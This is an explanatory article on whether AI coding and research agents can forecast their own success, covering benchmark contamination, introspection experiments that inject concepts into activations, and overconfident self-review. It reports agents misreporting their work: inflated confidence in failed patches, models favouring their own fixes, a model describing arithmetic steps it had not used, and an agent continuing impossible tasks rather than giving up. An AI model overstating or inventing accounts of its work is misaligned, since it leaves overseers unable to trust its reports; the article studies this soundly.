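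NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the ten date bugs a hundred times each would show very precisely how often the agent fixes those ten. It would be much less informative about the next date bug, and less still if all ten came from the same faulty function. A capability profile describes kinds of task, so the number of different bugs the shop tests usually matters more than the number of attempts at each.

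### Comparing the agent with an outside forecaster

The developer could also get a forecast without asking the agent. The simplest forecast is the agent's past success rate. In the worked example, this constant forecast of 0.4 has a much better Brier score than the agent's own estimates. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number.

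Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built a forecaster that knows more about each task. It adapts item response theory, a method from exam design that gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty:

```
P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)
```

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The usual version needs past results for every agent and every task, so it can't estimate the chance of success on a new bug.

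Ge and colleagues therefore estimate difficulty from features of the task. Claude Opus 4.6 rates it on criteria such as how much specialised knowledge a fix needs and how complex the change is. An agent running GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates further features, such as how widely the fix is likely to spread. Another model turns the task and its reference solution into a long list of numbers. A linear regression fitted to tasks of known difficulty then uses the ratings and these numbers to estimate the new task's difficulty. An agent's ability is the sum of one number for its model and another for its scaffold, the software around the model. This allows forecasts for a new pairing of model and scaffold if each has appeared before.

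They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, GSO (making programs run faster) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). These are the AUROCs for tasks left out of the fitting:

| Forecast based on | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Ratings from the problem statement alone | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
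| Ratings and text features, with solution | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Model fitted with the held-out results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The outsider's 0.841 and the date-bug agent's 0.625 don't show that the outsider is the better judge, because the 0.841 was measured across many agents. The forecast in the table's top row gives each agent the same probability on every task, so its AUROC for any single agent would be 0.5. It reaches about 0.7 because Ge and colleagues pool many agents, and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Part of every figure in the table comes from knowing which agent is strong, which doesn't help in choosing among one agent's tasks.

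The forecaster also has information that an agent lacks before it starts work, including the reference solution and, for some of the ratings, the tests. With only the problem statement, the forecaster does slightly worse than the simple average on GSO. Ge and colleagues score the ranking of the forecasts but not their calibration, so a forecast of 0.7 might not mean a 70% chance. A fair comparison would give one agent and the forecaster the same information about the same tasks, then compare their Brier scores as well as their AUROCs.

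Results from other agents are very informative. For new pairings of model and scaffold on tasks that others had already attempted, the method reached 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using only the share of other agents that had solved each task gave 0.852 and 0.839. The method can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Its initial estimate of a new pairing's ability was about as accurate as one from ten randomly chosen tasks, although that advantage disappeared by about 40 tasks.

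Prediction was much weaker on a benchmark that was new to the method. The AUROC of the best version, which used ratings alone, fell to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. A software team's own tickets would be at least as unfamiliar to the method as these benchmarks.

### From benchmark success to real work

An agent's forecast of its own performance can likewise match its results on a benchmark and still be far too high for the job.

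A model may already have been trained on the tasks used to test it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks or their solutions have ended up in training data. A model that has memorized a fix will succeed more often on the benchmark than on similar new bugs.

Conditions also change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents tuned their programs on flight data from 2005 and 2006, but on data from 2007 the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

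Code that passes the tests may still not be what the user wanted. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, which may do better. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers, and METR does not rule out that they could have passed with feedback or better instructions.

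Scoring an agent by tests alone can hide a lot of overconfidence. Suppose the agent gives itself a 60% chance of fixing each date bug, and 60% of its fixes pass the tests, so its calibration looks perfect. If the shop's developer would accept only half of the fixes that pass, the real success rate is 30%, and the agent is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The shop can reduce the gap by testing the agent on the shop's own recent tickets and counting a fix as a success only if the developer accepts it. The agent needs to know that rule when it forecasts its results. Human judgement is noisy, though. When METR's maintainers reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%.

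## What a model can sense about its own knowledge

The coding agent's 90% estimate that it had fixed the sales report could have come from either of two sources. One is evidence that any reader of the transcript could have used, namely that two tests had passed and the change was small. The other is the model's internal state as it wrote the fix, which may have carried information about whether the fix was right that never appeared in the text. Calibration and discrimination scores can't be used to distinguish these sources, because an estimate from either one can be accurate.

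How the shop should collect an agent's estimates depends on what they are based on. If they are based only on public evidence, another model can make them from the same transcript, and Anthropic found that a separate judge is easier to make sceptical than an agent judging its own work. If they are based partly on a private signal, someone has to ask the agent while it works, because the night session gets only the transcript.

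### Private signals and public evidence

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states if they can know them in a way that nobody else can. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to go by your face or what you tell them. The paper adapts the idea to language models with a strict definition. A model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and the model can use it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably work it out.

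*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" standard for introspection that doesn't require privileged access. Under this standard, a self-report counts as introspection if it gives insight into the model's inner workings and is based on the model's internal activity at the time. In one example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

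Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, showed a problem with this standard. They asked models for a "crazy" or "factual" sentence at a range of temperatures. The models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is sensible because a developer could measure an agent's chance of fixing a bug by running it fifty times, but a good estimate from asking the agent once would still be useful.

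Researchers can look for a private signal in several ways:

| Experiment | Result that points to a private signal |
|---|---|
| Give another model the same text | The model predicts itself better than the other model does |
| Change the model's internal state but not the text | The model's report changes to match |
| Measure the cues in the text and correct for them | The model's choices still follow its own uncertainty |

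### Acting on confidence

The early work mostly tested whether models' estimates were accurate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open-ended questions, a model first proposed an answer and then estimated P(True), the probability that the answer was correct. These estimates improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts.

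They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. The ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the context contained a relevant source or a hint. Someone reading the same text could have raised their estimate for the same reasons, so this accuracy alone isn't evidence of a private signal.

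Ackerman uses games to test whether models act on their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Before playing, the model sees feedback on the teammate's answers to earlier questions, so it can judge how good the teammate is. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman identified these questions in an earlier test without a teammate.

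Difficult questions often look difficult, so a model could play well by using surface cues. Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, how hard people had rated it. For models whose answer probabilities are available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

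After these corrections, many models still tended to keep the questions they had earlier answered correctly, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation was at most 0.3. At 0.3, a model's earlier success accounts for about 9% of the variation in its choices that the cues don't explain.

Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads probability over several. The correlation between a model's choices and its entropy reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is better evidence of a private signal, because entropy measures the model's own uncertainty. Ackerman acknowledges that unmeasured cues could still explain part of the correlation.

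The models also made poor use of the signal they had. Surface cues often predicted their choices as well as or better than their own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the cues that influenced those choices pushed them in the wrong direction. Several models left factual questions with numerical answers to their teammate even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. In most other cases, the team would have done better if the stronger player had answered everything.

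In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in the game with how often they did so when told only that the answer had been lost in transmission. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that a simpler strategy, such as picking an implausible option, could not explain.

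Newer models generally did better in both games. The most recent ones tested were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both from August 2025, and later models may do better still.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether 21 open models use their own sentence probabilities when asked about grammar. A language model gives every sentence a probability, which researchers can measure directly, and it will usually rate "the keys are here" as more likely than "the keys is here". Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better English. If the model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

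The correlation between a model's answers to grammar questions and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood them. A second experiment asked which word should come next, sometimes in random strings of words with no right answer, and the result was the same.

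This appears to conflict with the results of *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of a reply they would give. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts could. Song and colleagues reply that the ability may depend on that training, and that differences between two models can make it easier for each to predict itself. They also accept that larger closed models might pass their test.

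Their result doesn't rule out the weak signal in Ackerman's games either. A model may be able to use its uncertainty about a question it is answering even if it can't report the probability it would give to a sentence.

### Changing a model's internal state

The most direct evidence of a private signal comes from experiments on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models by adding a known concept to their activations and asking whether they noticed anything.

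Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording the activations just before the model replied to a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the pattern while the model answered. The prompt didn't mention bread, so another reader could not have guessed the word from it.

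Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. To count as a success, it had to report an injected thought before naming the concept, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

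Most trials still failed. In one, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. In the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly. The models often added vivid descriptions of what the thought felt like, which they may have made up.

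In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false positives across a range of prompts. They conclude that the ability comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It can probably be strengthened, since a vector they trained for the purpose raised detection by about 75%.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what happens in reflection. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement about its past output therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The experiment also shows that altering a model's activations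 can mislead it about its own actions.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied activations that arise normally rather than artificially injected ones. Its method is based on neurofeedback, in which people learn to influence a live measurement of their own brain activity. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families each read a series of sentences, labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along one direction, and then had to label a new sentence.

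Accuracy improved with more examples, and fastest for a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. It was lower for directions that explained little of the variation in the activations, and it stayed well below the theoretical maximum. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what happens inside them.

Even that may be too generous, because a model could learn the task from the text without sensing its own activations. If sentences about helping people get a 1 and sentences about hurting them get a 0, the rule is clear from the sentences alone. Aoki and colleagues raise this objection to a related set of experiments, in which models had to change their activations instead of reporting them. In their version, four Llama and Qwen models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to maximise a score computed from their activations, which was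 the only feedback they received. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction, but all the effects were small. On the sentiment task, the models' activations became more positive even when the scores were random, so without that control the shift could have been mistaken for an ability to control their activations. Aoki and colleagues note that stronger models might succeed.

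The objection is weaker against *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which kept the text the same and replaced part of the models' internal state. Their reports changed with the state, so the reports can't have come from the text alone.

### Judging what is needed and acting on it

A signal helps an agent only if it changes what the agent does. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) used a method called KAPRO to compare the tools that 18 models listed as necessary with the tools they used. They built 1,076 tasks. Some require outside tools, such as a live weather service, some require none, such as translation, and some combine both. In one session, the model lists the tools it would need without starting the task. In another, it does the task normally while the software records the tools it uses.

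Both lists get a score for their overlap with the correct one:

```
score = tools on both lists / tools on either list
        (1 if both lists are empty)
```

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there. The agent needs only the weather service. If it also looks up Paris in an encyclopedia, it scores 1/2. On tasks that require no tools, the score is simply the share of tasks on which the model lists or uses none:

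| Model | Lists no tools | Uses no tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% |

GPT-5 judged that it needed no tool and then used one anyway on 39% of these tasks. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at judging what it needed but used unnecessary tools more often. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

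On tasks that require tools, every model scored above 96% for listing them, but a model that always lists tools would also score well. Qwen3-Max scored 99% on those tasks, but it also listed tools on 87% of the tasks that needed none.

KAPRO doesn't test for a private signal, because Li and colleagues decided which tools were unnecessary by applying general rules about what language models can do, and another reader could apply the same rules to the task. They didn't measure each model's ability. Using an unnecessary tool may also be a reasonable precaution. For example, the coding agent should run the full test suite even when it is confident. The gap between the columns still shows that a model's stated view of what it needs is a poor guide to what it will do.

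*Agentic Self-Awareness* looks at a more serious mismatch, in which an agent recognises that a task is impossible but continues anyway. In one task, the user asks for eleven lost records when only five ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks (84%), but it also avoided inventing a result, formally gave up and stated the right reason in only 26 (41%). It may have failed some of the other 28 only because it stated the wrong reason, so it did not necessarily continue knowingly in all of them.

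It also matters whether the model or the software around it writes the formal notice of giving up. In one condition, the software wrote the notice whenever it detected an obstacle. A simple score would have credited the model in 53 of the 64 tasks, although it wrote none of the notices. A reviewer who saw only those records would think the model much better at recognising its limits than it was.

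The agent had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared during the work. Even after the researchers had tuned the surrounding software, it correctly gave up on only 44% of these tasks on the command line, though there were only nine of them. When the obstacle was visible from the start, it correctly gave up on 65% to 97%. On 11 new tasks with late obstacles in a simulated retail job, it never gave up correctly. This is worrying for long tasks, because by the time the obstacle appears, the agent has already done a lot of work assuming it can succeed.

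### What a review of a long task can use

The night session can't access the activations that produced the fix. It computes new ones as it reads the transcript, and these also reflect everything that came after the fix, including the confident reply to the user. Context can change a model's answer as well as its confidence. In the Delegate Game, when models kept a question instead of delegating it, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, although nothing relevant had changed.

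To use a private signal, the shop has to record it during the work. The software could prompt the agent for a probability before each important change, or save the probabilities the model gave to the options it considered. The night session could then check the least certain steps first and compare the recorded numbers with the test results. An agent could also respond to a low number immediately by running more tests or asking a person. Evidence from Ackerman's games suggests that such numbers would help in choosing what to check but would be too weak to justify skipping a check.

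Asking a model to reconsider can also help. After one neutral request to do so, the retail agent in *Agentic Self-Awareness* corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and abandoned only 2.5% of its correct ones. It may have found new evidence between the two judgements, so the improvement may not be due to introspection. In command-line tasks, the request led to no corrections, though judgements made after it had to meet a stricter test than those made before.

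These signals are much less likely to cover a whole task. Binder and colleagues found that their trained models predicted some properties of their own longer replies no better than if they had always guessed the most common behaviour. They suggest that a model predicts itself by briefly simulating its answer, which it can't do for a long one. An agent fixing a bug may write dozens of replies, with tool results in between that no model could simulate in advance. We would have to test agents on such tasks to learn whether they can forecast their success by other means.

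The signals also don't explain why the agent chose a particular step. Ji-An and colleagues describe an earlier study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One mechanism in the model estimated that the sum was near 92, but when researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described steps it had not used. On another arithmetic problem, its explanation matched its computation. A review of the sales report could likewise give a true or invented explanation of why the agent added exactly one hour.

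A private signal can also reveal only the doubts a model has. If the agent never considered summer time, it may have had no doubt to record about July orders, and only the failed test would reveal the mistake to the night session.

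## Predicting success before, during and after a task

The coding agent could have estimated its chance of fixing the sales report when it had read only the complaint, while it worked, and after the two tests passed. It had more evidence each time, so its estimates should have become more accurate. Barkan and colleagues expected this of the agents they tested, but most of the models' estimates did not improve. In later experiments, agents' confidence fell during a task whether or not the task was going well, and their judgements of finished work seemed no better than forecasts made before the work began.

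### Forecasts made before the work begins

Barkan and colleagues tested advance forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each task in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after a favourable forecast would be "a very costly mistake" and asked the model to think carefully, but it did not mention that models tend to be too optimistic.

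Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked successes above failures more often than chance (AUROC above 0.5). A developer could therefore recalibrate the estimates to correct the overconfidence and still make some use of the ranking.

More capable models did not reliably make better forecasts. Barkan and colleagues found no trend in the Llama and GPT families when they ordered the models by general test scores. Claude models with higher scores were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, although most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both have much stronger successors. These two models also had to forecast with their hidden reasoning turned off, so they might have done better in normal use.

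Each of those tasks takes a single reply. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 much longer tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success, without access to any private signal from the agent doing the work.

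Before the work began, the forecaster could read the code but not run it. Its estimates of success averaged about 70% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved 35% of the tasks; 99% for Gemini, which solved 22%; and 64% for Claude, which solved 27%. Gemini's forecasts were almost useless for choosing between tasks because nearly all of them were 99%.

### Confidence during the work

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the agent saw how many calls it had used and estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue. When it submitted its fix, it estimated how likely the fix was to have worked. The researchers told the agents to try their best at the tasks, but said they would evaluate the estimates rather than the agents' success.

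The study tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. All were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting a fix than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't, and sometimes did worse.

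The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Their discrimination improved early on, then fell below its starting level. Barkan and colleagues explain that these models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail.

Suppose the shop's agent starts by estimating about a 70% chance of fixing each bug. After ten steps, its estimate is 90% for the bugs it will fix and still 70% for the others, so the estimates separate the two groups perfectly. By the fortieth step, its estimate for the others has also risen to 90%. The average estimate is now at its highest, but the estimates no longer help the developer choose which fixes to check. Several Sonnet models regained some ability to distinguish successes from failures when the software asked them to reflect on the fix they had submitted.

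Kaddour and colleagues found confidence moving in the opposite direction. They showed the forecaster the transcript of the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, and asked it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. These are the average forecasts, with the ones made before and after the work for comparison:

| Model | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | Actual success |
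|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Kaddour and colleagues call the decline in confidence "cold feet". The average forecasts for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed stayed within five percentage points of each other, so the decline did little to show which tasks would fail. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks that succeeded and 38 points on those that failed. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but it solved only 22 tasks, too few for a precise estimate.

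GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts were better calibrated 75% of the way through a task than before or after it, with an ECE of 0.19. But they barely distinguished successful runs from failures (AUROC 0.53), so a developer who used them to stop the least promising runs would have been choosing almost at random.

Claude's average forecast of success rose from 17% when it saw an unfinished transcript to 61% when it saw a finished patch. The actual success rate was 27% in both cases. Its confidence seems to have depended much more on what it was shown than on how well the work was going.

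It isn't clear why the Sonnet models gained confidence in one study while Claude Opus 4.5 lost it in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an outside reader to look for signs of trouble. The studies also used different models and benchmarks.

Agents that search for information judge their results much better at the end of a task than partway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of hard research questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and at the final step this stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and after 90% of the steps all of them were still below 0.70. Combining the measures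 did not help.

Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches. Then it combined the clues, found a promising name, and finished with 95% confidence. The early estimates were about searches that it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of such questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and an average of 8.5 times per run. Confidence before the last change was only weakly related to the outcome, and the relationship was stronger after it.

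Something similar could happen in the shop if the agent gives up on adding a fixed hour and writes a proper summer-time rule. Its confidence in the first approach would then be of little use in predicting whether the second will work. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a run that ended with low confidence worked better than interrupting runs midway.

Scores for estimates made during a task also need careful interpretation. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the right target as the chance of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. It warns that pooling estimates from many steps and tasks produces a score that reflects the number of steps taken and the difficulty of the task as well as foresight. If hard bugs take longer, for example, an agent will appear to foresee failure just by lowering its estimate at every step. Barkan and colleagues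 largely avoid the problem of step count by comparing estimates after the same number of tool calls, but an agent can still score well by recognising hard tasks, without noticing whether its own attempt is going wrong.

### Judging a finished fix

After the work, the forecaster in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment received the task and the finished patch. It could read the changed code but could not run tests. Developers would most want a reliable forecast at this stage, since they could use it to decide which fixes need human review. The forecasts averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, all more than 30 percentage points above the actual success rates.

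The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed fixes put the chance of success at 70% or higher, but only 11% of the forecasts for successful fixes put it below 30%. A developer who accepted every fix rated above 70% would have accepted many failed fixes and rejected few good ones.

Faulty tests could explain some of the gap, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and their tests had rejected a correct fix every time, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below each model's average forecast.

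Forecasts made before the work seemed to distinguish successes from failures better than those made after it. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. This would be a strange result, because the later forecaster had the same information plus the patch. An ideal forecaster could ignore the patch if it didn't help, so having it should never make the forecasts worse.

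Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the forecaster stop considering the task's difficulties. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent would need the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine. After reading the patch, the forecaster judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

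But none of the differences in AUROC was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Confirming a difference of 0.04 would take roughly 1,750 tasks if the two sets of forecasts were independent, and probably somewhat fewer because both sets concern the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models differed in the same direction, but by chance alone all three would differ in this particular direction one time in eight. It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch did not noticeably help.

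Another possible cause is that models favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average estimated chance of success of 74%, and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. The judges were overconfident in every combination, so using a different model as the reviewer would probably still produce inflated estimates.

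### Searching for bugs before giving a number

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a bug-finding prompt, in which they asked the reviewer to look for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail, and to report what it found before estimating the probability that the patch was correct. In the ordinary prompt, they asked only for the estimate.

The difference was clear on a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where a search result had to include a new identifier. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer saw that this matched how the code treated other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and noticed that a later function left the new field out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

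Bug-finding lowered ECE for every model. A lower ECE can come about in two ways, however. The prompt may make the reviewer more pessimistic about everything, which helps when most fixes fail, or it may help the reviewer notice which fixes are bad. To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell on fixes that passed the tests and on fixes that failed:

| Ordinary review → bug-finding | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
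|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Fall in forecast, successful fixes | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in forecast, failed fixes | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the forecasts fell by almost the same amount on good and bad fixes, so subtracting about 12 points from every ordinary forecast would have had much the same effect. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration with Platt scaling, which fits a curve much like the one for the date bugs. It reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. The recalibrated forecasts would still be little help in choosing between fixes, because their AUROC remains 0.58.

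Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on failed fixes than on successful ones, which is consistent with a real gain in information and could not have come from recalibration. But there were so few tasks that chance could also explain the difference (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

The bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones, and took almost twice as many steps. If the shop only wants calibrated probabilities, it should first try recalibrating ordinary reviews against its own test results, which costs almost nothing once it has the records. Bug-finding reviews can also help developers repair a patch, which none of these scores measure. The review of the OpenLibrary patch produced a specific claim that a developer could check and use to correct the fix, which is much more useful than an estimate of "25%" without a reason.

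Combining the forecasts made before and after the work gave mixed results. Taking the higher of the two produced the best AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.68, but increased its overconfidence to 44 points. Taking the lower one improved calibration, though less than bug-finding did. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

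### How tools affect confidence

Besides reading code, agents run programs and search the web, and the output can change how confident they are. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of tool using Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The model answered general-knowledge questions with and without web search, and solved maths problems with and without a program that runs Python code. In a third condition, the model had extra training in using the tool.

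To see how tools changed unjustified confidence, they looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong, and averaged the confidence each version gave to its wrong answers:

| Questions | No tool | Tool, by instruction only | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (Python) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
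| MATH-500 (Python) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues think this is because the tools give different kinds of feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message. A search almost always returns something, and the pages often share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may then become more confident just because it has searched.

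The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because the tool and the subject changed together. Some of the contrast could come from the difference between general knowledge and maths. Confidence on the maths problems also began at 97%, which left it little room to rise. Even where running code helped, the model gave its wrong answers an almost 90% probability of being correct. Xuan and colleagues tested only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, on tasks with short answers.

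The shop's coding agent was too confident even with the better kind of feedback, because its two tests covered only winter orders. Before relying on a passing test, an agent should ask which mistakes the test could have caught.

### Estimating how long a task will take

Runtime is a useful comparison because a clock can measure it without the doubts that come with judging success by a test suite. Developers also need to know how long a job will take before handing it over. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 worked in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents made their forecasts in one session and did the tasks in another, without a time limit.

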